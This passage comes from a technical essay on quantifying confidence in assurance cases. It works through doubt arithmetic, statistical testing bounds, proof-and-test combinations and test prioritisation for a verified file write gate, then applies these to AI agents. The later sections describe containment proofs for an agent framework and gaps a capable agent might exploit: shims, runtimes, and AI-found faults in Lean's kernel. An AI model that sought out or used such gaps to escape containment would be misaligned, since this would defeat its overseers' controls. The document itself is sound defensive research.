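At first, the owner can be at least 70% confident in P. If the six doubts were independent and P failed whenever one of them was justified, multiplying the six confidences would give 73%.

Barrett and colleagues added up the doubts in a fragment of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The fragment's claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It has seven components, made up of three supporting claims and four side conditions. For 95% confidence in the whole, the seven doubts may total only 0.05, or about 0.007 each, so each component needs a confidence of about 99.3%. Multiplying the confidences gives almost the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be extremely hard to reach, and a full safety case has many more components.

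They also write that the lower bound on confidence assumes independent claims, which is a mistake. Multiplication needs independence, but the sum does not.

### What one clean test changes

A test that lowers the doubt in A1 from 0.10 to 0.02 lowers the total doubt by 0.08. Testing the hardware could lower the total by at most 0.01, however long the tests ran.

A test does not raise the guaranteed confidence if the doubts still add up to more than one afterwards. In Barrett and colleagues' illustrative example, the doubts add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Raising confidence in one component from 0.6 to 0.85 reduces the total to 1.25, and the guarantee is still zero. If the component confidences are multiplied instead, the same improvement raises overall confidence from 17% to 25%.

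How far a clean test lowers a doubt depends on how likely the test was to expose the fault. Let *d* be the doubt before the test and *q* the chance that the test would fail if the assumption were false. If a true assumption always passes, Bayes' rule gives the doubt after a clean result:

*d′ = d(1 − q) / (1 − dq)*.

Suppose the owner tests the definition of "inside" by planting links in `/work` and checking which files change. If the test would catch 80% of the ways the definition might be wrong, a clean result lowers the doubt from 0.10 to about 0.02, as in the table. If it would catch only 20% of them, the doubt falls to about 0.08. If the oracle shares the specification's mistake, *q* is zero for that mistake and a clean result is no evidence against it.

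This formula does not include the number of tests. Testing a million similar paths may give a smaller *q* than testing five well-chosen links. The owner can roughly estimate *q* by putting wrong definitions into a copy of the gate and counting how many the tests catch. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to plant mistakes they have already thought of.

### Three divided by n

Statistical testing gives a different kind of result, an upper limit on how often the running system fails. Suppose the gate lets a bad write through on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent requests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

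*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean requests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of this length would have had less than a 5% chance.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. Their calculation requires a perfect oracle and test cases that occur with the same probabilities as in real use. The system must also stay the same, so the count restarts at zero for a new version of the gate unless the owner can justify carrying over the old results.

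Test statistics can still be useful after a single failure. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, note that 6,635 successful demands and one failure support the same claim as about 4,600 successful demands with no failures.

The rule becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours for some aircraft electronics. Supporting this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The main protection system at Sizewell B was originally required to have at most a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review showed that a simpler backup system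 could provide more of the required reliability. Statistical tests after licensing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

Some doubt always remains after such tests, and Bishop and colleagues calculate how much it can raise the probability of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, but cannot say how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail on every demand. This makes the overall chance of failure on the next demand about 0.0105, roughly 20 times the expert's limit of one in 2,000. After 50 representative demands without a failure, the worst-case chance drops to 0.00057, because a system that nearly always fails would have failed by then.

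### Fuzzers and attackers

The rule does not give a valid limit on the rate of memory faults in lean-zip's verified code from its 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, because those runs are neither representative of real use nor independent. A fuzzer generates inputs to reach new code or provoke errors, and often makes each one by altering an earlier one. If the rule did apply, it would put the rate below about one in 35 million.

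Fuzzing can make the gate look better or worse than it is in use. A fuzzer that generates random paths will almost never produce the name of a hard link to the configuration file, even if users write to that link every day. Another fuzzer might make the gate look worse by sending malformed requests half the time, although users rarely send any. Testers could correct for the difference if they knew how often each type of request occurs in the fuzzing and in real use, but they usually don't, especially for inputs nobody has thought of.

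Fuzzing can still reduce doubt about an assumption through *q*. A fuzzer that deliberately repeats packets has a good chance of exposing a shim that mishandles repeats, so a clean result is some evidence that the shim handles them correctly. But *q* is estimated by judging which faults the fuzzer can reach, not by counting runs.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is no evidence of safety against an attacker, however realistic the tests are. The Lean runtime reserves too little memory for only 24 of the roughly 18 billion billion sizes that a ZIP header can contain. The failure rate with ordinary files is therefore practically zero, but someone who knows about the overflow can write one of those 24 sizes into the header and succeed every time. The owner needs to know whether a damaging input exists and how hard it is to find, so proofs and attempts by skilled attackers provide better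 evidence than random samples.

### A proof leg and a testing leg

Statistical testing has assumptions of its own, and they limit what more tests can achieve. Let *a* be the doubt that remains because the number of tests is finite, and *p* the doubt about the test's assumptions, such as the oracle and the choice of requests. Bloomfield and Littlewood show that the doubt in the claim is then at most

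*a(1 − p) + p*.

If both are 0.01, they add up to a bound of about 0.02. Millions of further tests can reduce *a* to nearly zero, but the bound cannot fall below 0.01. At that stage, the owner gains more from checking the oracle than from running more tests.

A second leg can help with this. In another example, Bloomfield and Littlewood set the doubt about the proof's assumptions, the doubt about the test's assumptions and *a* all to 0.1. The tests alone then give 81% confidence, and the proof alone gives 90%. With both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests also fail to reveal the problem. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the doubt is at most

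*0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019*,

which means a confidence of 98.1%. If the test's assumptions fail in half the cases where the proof's do, the same formula gives 94.5%. If the two always fail together, it gives 90%, and the tests have added nothing to the proof.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. A team that discovers its tests did not resemble real use has reason to wonder whether it understood the requirements when it wrote the specification.

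Littlewood and Wright build this connection into a larger model. It contains the system's true failure probability, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the results of the proof and the tests, and the decision to accept the claim. The assessor's beliefs determine whether a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more or less likely. Littlewood and Wright also make the pessimistic assumptions that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

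One of their calculations shows how much the oracle matters. The assessor is 80% confident in the specification, the proof succeeds, and 4,602 tests find no failure. If a wrong specification always comes with a wrong oracle, the doubt that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 is 0.098. If a wrong specification never comes with a wrong oracle, the doubt is 0.00022, more than 400 times smaller. An owner may therefore gain more confidence by showing that the oracle does not depend on the specification than by running ten times as many tests.

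In Littlewood and Wright's example of the benefit of two legs, the doubt is 0.12 with the proof alone, 0.12 with the tests alone and 0.045 with both. The second leg cuts the doubt to a little over a third, but the assumed beliefs are unusually favourable. Under them, the oracle is right in 71% of the cases where the specification is wrong, but in only 38% of the cases where the specification is right. The paper gives the covariance between the two as 0.075, but its own figures yield −0.075. If the overall doubts about specification and oracle stay the same but are unrelated, the paper's formula gives a doubt of 0.069 with both legs. If the two tend to be wrong together, with a covariance of +0.075, the formula gives 0.091, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

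### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof makes things worse. At first, the assessor is 80.0% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Each leg helps on its own, but the two together do worse than the tests alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
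| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding a successful proof to the tests raises the assessor's doubt about the specification almost 90-fold, from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, the assessor believed beforehand that only about one program in 100 is completely free of faults, so a proof against a correct specification would nearly always fail. In the model, however, every proof against a wrong specification succeeds. After the tests, a successful proof is therefore about 90 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct. A wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle in this example, and a wrong oracle would have missed any failures, so the proof also gives the assessor reason to suspect that the clean tests are not evidence of a correct program.

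Tests can have a similar effect without a proof. In another example, 17,921 tests with no failures reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run of passes suggests that the test oracle is broken.

Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for numbers that produce these results, and say some of the beliefs look unrealistic. The assumption that any program passes against a wrong specification also exaggerates the effect. A wrong specification often makes a proof fail, for example when it requires too much. If the claim is that the system never fails, tests that find no failures can never lower confidence in the model.

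But an assessor who would be surprised to see a proof succeed so easily has reason to recheck the specification. The owner of the gate can respond by testing the specification and the oracle. If the planted links behave correctly, and the record of files outside `/work` shows a deliberate bad write by the owner, a flawed specification becomes a less likely explanation for the easy proof. Such tests support both legs of the argument at once. The sum of doubts also remains valid, provided the assessor revises every doubt after each result, not only the one the test targeted.

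### A channel that may be perfect

Safety systems often have two channels, each of which can bring the system to a safe state on its own. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, both will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. The same unusual demands may defeat both channels, so they could fail together on as many as one demand in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is allowed. Channel A is ordinary and presumably has faults, but there is evidence about how often it fails. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, restate the result:

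*probability of system failure ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B)*.

Here *pfd(A)* is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *pnp(B)* is the probability that B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault is settled before any demand arrives, so a difficult demand cannot make a fault more likely. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

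A proof suits this formula well because it supports the claim that a component never fails but gives little information about how often the component would fail if the proof did not apply. Suppose the write gate is channel B and an ordinary, well-tested filter is channel A. The machine writes only if both approve, and refusing is always safe. The filter wrongly approves one bad request in 1,000. "Perfect" has to describe the gate as it runs on this machine, so the doubt about whether the gate is perfect includes the doubts about A1, A3, A4 and A5, which total 0.20 in the table above. The bound is then 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, and testing the definition of "inside" lowers it to 0.00012.

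This product cannot include the doubts about A2 and the final step, because a maintenance script that bypasses the gate also bypasses the filter, and the nightly copying job defeats both. The result also does not hold for an attacker who chooses requests to exploit the filter's faults, because *pfd(A)* describes random demands.

The formula also assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor has beliefs about them, and Zhao and colleagues point out that these beliefs will not be independent. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers of both channels are equally likely to be careful or careless:

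- If they are careful, A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of a fault.
- If they are careless, A fails on one in 100 and B has a 10% chance of a fault.

Multiplying the average for A by the average for B gives about 0.00028. The correct figure is 0.0005, nearly twice as much, which comes from calculating the product for each case and then averaging.

### A formula for each type of argument

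Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences throughout a safety case. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this in general, because both methods give very low confidence for large cases and take almost no account of how the argument works. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its subclaims are related.

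They illustrate the formulas with three subclaims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Take a weighted average | 86.5% |
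| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

In the third row, the second and third confidences become 89% and 95% because they are conditional on the earlier subclaims being true. Whichever formula they use, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in the side condition that justifies the step. For example, testing with a doubt of 5% and program analysis with a doubt of 10% give a combined doubt of 0.5% if they are independent. If the assessor is only 90% confident that they are independent and sufficient, the overall confidence drops to about 89.5%.

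The method makes sense for an argument divided by hazard, in which each part covers its own share of the risk. Averaging would be wrong for the assumptions of a proof, because the theorem needs every one of A1 to A5. The average doubt in the first column of the gate's table is 0.05, so an assessor who averaged would report 95% confidence, where the sum of the doubts guarantees only 70%.

Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this mistake in one of their own examples. They average 99% confidence in the specification, 92% in the oracle and 97% in the test results to get 96% confidence that the software is correct. But a wrong oracle alone could make the tests worthless, and adding the three doubts (1%, 8% and 3%) leaves only 88% confidence. They acknowledge that the average ignores the connections between the three, and switch to a model like Littlewood and Wright's. In that model, incorrect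 software passes the tests about 33% of the time. If the developers first confirm that the specification is suitable for testing, the figure falls to about 13%, since the oracle is then more likely to be right. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that these numbers were "plucked from the air", but the direction of the effect is plausible and supports checking the oracle before relying on it.

### Are such numbers credible?

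In the most detailed criticism, NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods and constructed examples in which nine gave implausible results. In one type of example, one of twenty claims has almost no support, but the overall confidence stays high because the other 19 are well supported. In another, reducing confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

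Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results in practice, and they conclude that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Most proposals came with a single illustrative example. The developers of one method tested it on 31 master's students, partly with the same data they had used to set it up. The developers of another asked 21 safety experts whether it would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed that it would.

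Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method begins only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers would reject a claim with almost no support at that stage, so high confidence in the other 19 could not obscure it. Their method would also multiply by the 0.01%, leaving practically no confidence in the system. This deals with the extreme examples but not milder ones. If 19 necessary claims each have 99% confidence and one has 80%, reviewers may well accept all 20. The average is then 98%, while summing the doubts guarantees only 61%.

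The reply also doesn't meet the demand for validation, because the new method again comes with worked examples but no experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite surveys in which few practitioners were enthusiastic about numerical methods, and some doubted that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". They want numbers to supplement review, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding how much effort a given risk deserves. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view after trying the older method. They found credible numbers hard to obtain but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

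The sum of doubts avoids the fault that Graydon and Holloway exposed, since one weak premise always lowers the resulting confidence. Its weakness is the numbers people put into it. The published faults in verified systems do not show how often specifications or shims are wrong, so the gate's owner has no record to check a doubt of 0.02 in A1 against. If the right figure is 0.10, the limit on doubt in P should be 0.30, not 0.22, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

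## Which assumptions should be tested first?

Rough estimates of how doubtful each assumption is may be good enough for choosing the next test, even if they are too rough to support a figure for overall confidence, because the choice depends only on which test ranks first.

### Ranking defeaters

Barrett and colleagues propose a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. To complete a safety case, developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. The order still matters, because finding a problem late can make earlier work worthless. If the system is already in use, the delay also leaves people exposed to the fault for longer.

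The method has three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument.
2. Then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument.
3. Score the rest and work down from the highest score.

The score is

*(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)*.

Probability is the chance that the investigation will confirm the defeater. Impact is the rise in confidence in the main claim if the investigation refutes the defeater. The team judges effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and also chooses the three weights.

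Barrett and colleagues apply this to their claim about taking an AI system offline within seven days. One defeater is that past attacks of new types went undetected for weeks. It scores 1.38, using invented values of 0.75 for probability, 0.08 for impact and 0.6 for effort, with all weights set to 1. The other defeater is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. It scores 0.85, using values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, so the team would look at detection first.

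Because the formula adds probability and impact, a defeater that is certainly true but completely harmless would score 1.67 at an effort of 0.6, and would rank above both of these. The effort weight divides every score by the same number, so it does not affect the order. Changing it would therefore not help a team with few resources, which Barrett and colleagues suggest might be more sensitive to effort. The score also leaves out the chance that an investigation misses the problem, which is often considerable when the investigation is a test.

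### A priority index for the write gate

Multiplying the factors avoids the first problem, and adding the power of the test avoids the last. A simple index for a test is

*priority = d × h × q / c*.

Here *d* is the doubt about the assumption, *h* is the chance that the main claim fails if the assumption is false, *q* is the chance that the test reveals a false assumption, and *c* is the number of working days the test takes. The top of the fraction is roughly the chance that the test will uncover a fault that matters. When *d* is small, *d × q* is close to how much a clean result reduces the doubt.

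The table applies the index to the write gate, using the doubts from the earlier calculation. All the numbers are invented, and the last column is multiplied by 1,000.

| Premise and test | *d* | *h* | *q* | *c* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: plant links and see which files change | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 36 |
| A4: rerun the full proof check with a second checker | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 12 |
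| A2: test the shim and look for writes that bypass the gate | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |
| Step from A1–A5 to P: run the whole machine under load | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| A3: compare the operating system with the model | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| A5: run random instructions on the processor | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |

A3 has the second-largest doubt but comes fifth, because testing it is slow and may miss the fault. The toolchain comes second despite a doubt of only 0.01, because rerunning the proof check takes about two hours.

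Suppose the owner discovers that the test of A1 decides what is "inside" by the first letters of the path, just as the specification does. The test's chance of revealing a wrong definition might then drop from 0.8 to 0.05, which would lower A1's priority from 36 to about 2 and move it from first place to fifth. A1 is still as doubtful as before, so the owner should repair the test's oracle before running it.

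Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point with a measure of how well evidence *e* discriminates between a claim *c* and its negation:

*(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))*.

If a true assumption always passes the test, this equals *q*/(2 − *q*) for a clean result. The faulty oracle reduces it from 0.67 to 0.03, so a clean result would be almost worthless.

With ten working days, the owner can run the first four tests, which take 9.25 days. If none of them reveals a problem, the upper limit on doubt in P falls from 0.30 to about 0.17 by Bayes' rule. Nearly half of the remaining doubt comes from A3, which is still untested.

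Rough estimates are enough to put A1 first, since it would keep that place even if its doubt were only 0.04. The order of A2, the whole-machine run and A3 is much less certain, because an error of a factor of two or three in one estimate could reverse it. The index also treats each test as if it concerned only one premise. The whole-machine run might also reveal a fault in A2 or A3, and if it had a 20% chance of exposing each, its priority would rise from 5 to about 9.

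Barrett and colleagues would start with the step from A1–A5 to P, because it concerns the logic. There is a good case for spending an hour or two, before running any tests, asking how a file outside `/work` could change while all five assumptions hold. The long run under load can come later.

### Five ways to deal with an assumption

Besides testing a doubtful assumption, the owner could prove it, monitor it, redesign the system so that it no longer matters, or narrow the claim.

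| | Test | Prove | Monitor | Redesign | Narrow the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "inside" | Plant links | Prove that the specification rejects known bad cases | Record changes outside `/work` | Put `/work` on a file system of its own | Exclude folders that contain links |
| A2, no way round the gate | Intercept the shim's calls | Verify the shim | Compare disk writes with approvals | Let only the gate's account write | Cover only requests from the network |
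| A3, file-system model | Try odd paths | Use a verified file system | Check where the opened file really is | Stop other programs changing `/work` | Name one version of the operating system |
| A4, toolchain | Feed the checker false proofs | Use a verified compiler | Recheck the proof after each soundness fix | Avoid `native_decide` | Name the tool versions |
| A5, hardware | Compare the chip with its documentation | Use a verified processor | Use memory that reports errors | Remove devices with direct memory access | Exclude physical tampering |

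The same index can compare these responses if *q* stands for the share of the doubt or harm that a response removes. The owner must then subtract any new doubt the response introduces. For A3, a test takes five days and might miss the fault. Adding a check of the opened file's location before writing could take half a day, which still fits into the ten-day budget. The check prevents much of the harm when the file-system model is wrong, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

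Changing the design can take even less work. Hard links cannot cross file systems, so if `/work` has its own file system, no file inside it can be a hard link to the configuration file. The owner then no longer needs to test for hard links, though symbolic links still need a test.

A successful proof removes more doubt than a test. Of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, an assumption that failed in both Verdi and Chapar. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proofs about communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs they found.

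But this comparison covers only three prototypes, and IronFleet had less that could go wrong. It couldn't have Verdi's three disk bugs because it doesn't write its data to disk, and its messages fit into packets partly because its developers limited the size of the data. IronFleet also had four of the 16 bugs, as many as Chapar. One was in its specification and three were in its verification tools. So the evidence supports proving more of the shim, provided the owner also budgets for testing the specification and tools that the larger proof depends on.

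Reusing a shim would spread the cost of either response, and Fonseca and colleagues recommend well-documented shims that many projects can share.

Narrowing the claim, as HACMS did with communications security, takes almost no work, but it leaves the danger in place and makes the user responsible for it. This is reasonable only if the user knows about the new condition and can meet it.

### What aviation standards require

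Aircraft software certification has the longest-established rules on what proof can replace. Its main standard, DO-178C, has allowed developers to replace some kinds of testing with proof since late 2011. The supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its role.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, does not allow formal methods to replace all testing. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues from the group that drafted the supplement, said that testing would remain mandatory and would be the primary means of verifying the compiled program. Analysis could replace tests for some properties, such as the longest running time and stack memory use. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells verification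 tools, quotes an example in DO-333: "functional tests are always required to establish correctness of the overall system."

The reason is much the same as for A4 and A5. Tests under DO-178C run the compiled program in an environment representative of the aircraft's computer, so they also check the compiler's output. A proof about source code doesn't cover that output, so developers who use one in place of tests must also show that compilation preserved the properties they proved.

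Developers could qualify the compiler, but *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that this is rare because it takes so much effort. AdaCore suggests running the higher-level tests once with the proved conditions switched on as checks in the program. If no check fails, AdaCore considers this sufficient evidence about the compiler. Military Embedded Systems describes running the tests again without the checks and comparing the outputs, because the checks might affect how the compiler translates the rest of the program. Both methods take little effort, but neither can reveal a compiler error that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

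Proof also removes a useful by-product of testing. Engineers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and any part left over points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. DO-333 replaces this measurement with four tasks:

- Verify every assumption that the formal analysis makes.
- Show that the requirements cover all input conditions and all outputs.
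- Look for unintended connections between inputs and outputs.
- Find code that corresponds to no requirement.

Even so, Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, worried that without a practical substitute for the old measurement, developers might have to test almost as much as if they had proved nothing.

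Airbus had a better experience. For parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, it replaced tests of individual functions with proofs. It kept tests of the assembled software, which cover timing and hardware, and analysed the compiled code. Moy and Ledinot write that this took less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They give no figures, and people from Airbus and AdaCore helped write the paper.

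According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an unofficial explanation from a user group, using formal methods does not change the objectives for the compiled program but adds objectives for checking the verification itself.

Formal analysis tools need evidence too. Joyce quotes the draft supplement, which says developers should assess every tool that supports the analysis, qualify it where necessary, and justify the claim that the method never reports a false property as true. He found it unclear what would count as objective evidence for that claim. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* notes that formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, so contractors simulated the qualification of two tools between 2014 and 2016.

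*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), from a separate NASA project, investigates a way to avoid qualifying a large tool. The model checker, which searches the possible states of a system, would produce a certificate for each result. A separate program would check the certificate, and only that program would need qualification. This applies redesign to the toolchain and resembles the use of a proof-checking kernel in Lean or Rocq.

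Under these standards, even low-priority assumptions must be verified. The write gate's owner can use the index to decide which tests to run first, but would still need some evidence for A3 and A5.

### Attackers look for the weakest assumption

A serious objection to ranking by likelihood is that an attacker can deliberately trigger a fault that would rarely occur by chance. If the owner spends most of the budget on the most likely faults, an attacker can look for an unlikely one that nobody has tested.

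In ordinary use, another program will hardly ever break A3 by replacing a folder with a link in the instant between the gate's check and the write, but somebody with an account on the machine can attempt it thousands of times an hour. The owner should therefore estimate the chance that any usable fault exists, and set *h* according to the worst that someone could do with it. If *d* for A3 rises to 0.5 and *h* to 1, its priority goes from 4 to 50, ahead of A1. The owner should also revise the doubt about A4 if strangers or AI systems supply the proofs, since Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters more when the programmer is an adversary.

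With these estimates, the index still applies when an attacker has enough time to try everything. That attacker needs only one usable fault to succeed, so the doubts still add up, and reducing any of them helps.

An attacker with limited time will choose the easiest route. Suppose it would take a day to exploit the gap between check and write, a week to find a mistake in the definition of "inside", and a year to exploit the processor. Correcting the definition does not slow this attacker down until somebody has closed the gap. The owner should therefore deal with the easiest route first, estimate again, and continue until every known route would take longer than the attacker is likely to spend. The owner can still use the index to choose between tests of the same route.

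Both versions of the rule cover only routes the owner has thought of, so part of the budget should go to open-ended attacks like those in HACMS.

### When to stop

Adding costs to the index gives a rule for when to stop testing. If a day of testing costs $1,000 and a write outside `/work` would cost $500,000, a test is worth running when its priority is above 1,000/500,000, which is 0.002, or 2 on the table's scale. The first five tests are above this threshold, but the processor test is below it. If the loss would be $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.02 on the table's scale, and even the processor test is worth ten days.

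Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that a confidence figure could show when to stop work on less critical systems. They write that for the most critical systems, it may be clear that maximum effort is always necessary.

An assumption can have a low priority because the doubt about it is small or because the test is poor. If the owner stops testing A3 because the tests rarely reveal anything, a doubt of 0.08 remains in the case, and the owner still has to choose one of the other responses or accept the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a belief justified when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and when people have examined each remaining doubt and made a conscious decision about it. To apply this criterion, the owner would write down what remains uncertain about A3, why it is acceptable and who made that decision.

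The owner should rerun a test after repairing each fault it finds, because that fault may have hidden another, as two simpler bugs hid Verdi's stack overflow. The owner should also treat assumptions about similar code as more doubtful.

The decision to stop also no longer holds when the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching an estimated cost of renewal to claims in the safety case. After an update or a persistent alarm from a run-time monitor, the team would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. It would then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones in an order based on cost and safety. The researchers have so far implemented only the design stage, for an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. For the write gate, the owner could start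 with a short list of events that reopen an assumption: a new operating system for A3, a new compiler for A4, and a new maintenance script for A2.

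## How could a safety case for an AI system use such tests?

The write gate's theorem covers every request, including those sent by an AI agent (an AI model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser). A safety case for the agent could therefore use the gate's proof, and the tests of A1 to A5 would support the proof as before. Their contribution to the safety case depends on how much of the harm the agent could do involves changing files.

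### What people can prove around an AI model

Nobody can yet prove that today's most capable AI models will behave well in every situation they may meet. Good behaviour has no agreed formal definition, and the models' billions of parameters come from training rather than human design. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, given long-standing doubts about whether these methods are practical even for simpler software.

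The software that limits a model and connects it to the world is a better target for formal proof, because it is ordinary code with a definite purpose. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where progress would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Suggested projects include networks that provably limit how much data an agent can send out, and logs that are provably complete. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to make such proofs easier to produce. They think proofs cannot remove every risk, but that securing the parts people can define formally would leave agents far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

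One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could gain from this recommendation. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for such influence. Some of this work is already under way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon uses formal methods to verify some of its security measures for AI models.

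### Containment Verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the idea to an agent framework, the software that carries out the actions an AI model chooses. They verified PocketFlow, a very small framework, and believe they are the first to verify an agent framework by proof.

Their proof treats the AI model as a procedure that may return any action at all. PocketFlow's interface allows four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules. The agent may read only files under a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Formally, a policy is a condition

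*Π(s, a, e, s′)*

on the state *s* before a step, the AI's action *a*, the resulting event *e* (such as reading a file) and the state *s′* afterwards. The proof uses a simple abstract model of the framework and a more detailed concrete one, and needs three facts:

1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The two models start in matching states, and each concrete step matches an abstract step with the same action.
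3. If an abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the concrete step that matches it.

The abstract model can therefore match each step of the concrete model for any sequence of actions. Every abstract step satisfies the policy, so every concrete step does too.

This theorem is about modelled events. It applies to real files and networks only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney list this condition in their trusted base, which contains:

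- the policy
- the abstraction, which defines which states and events of the two models match
- the match between modelled events and real effects
- the verifier and compiler for Dafny, the language of the proof
- the shim, including the code that turns the AI model's text into one of the permitted types of action

The list does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. The items on the list closely resemble the write gate's assumptions. For example, a policy that compared only the text of a path would have the same problem with links as the gate's first definition of "inside".

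Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible action. But a more capable agent is more likely to find any gap in the shim, the Python runtime or the operating system. AI models have already found such faults in Lean's kernel and runtime. Moon and Varshney treat these faults as outside the theorem's scope and recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox. The proof also guarantees less when the interface permits a wider range of actions, and very little if one of them is to run any command on the machine.

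AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, so Moon and Varshney added automatic checks, including two negative tests. Verification had to fail when the main condition in the proof was stripped of its content, and when an AI model inserted a plausible mistake. All the specifications passed, but the checks missed one kind of fault. The template that the researchers supplied for the safety property did not fit one of the two agent programs they used. When the AI model writing the specification had access to that program's code, it left the unsuitable part of the template unused. The property then described a record that always stayed empty, so it was vacuous. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the program can reach.

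They also ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compiler preserved the rules. It is much weaker evidence that every effect passes through the framework, because an effect that bypassed the framework would also be missing from its records. Testing that assumption requires monitoring the files and the network from outside the framework.

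### A fragment for an agent behind the write gate

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to draft and edit documents on one computer. The agent can read files in `/work`, send write requests to the gate and exchange messages with staff. Its safety case contains this claim:

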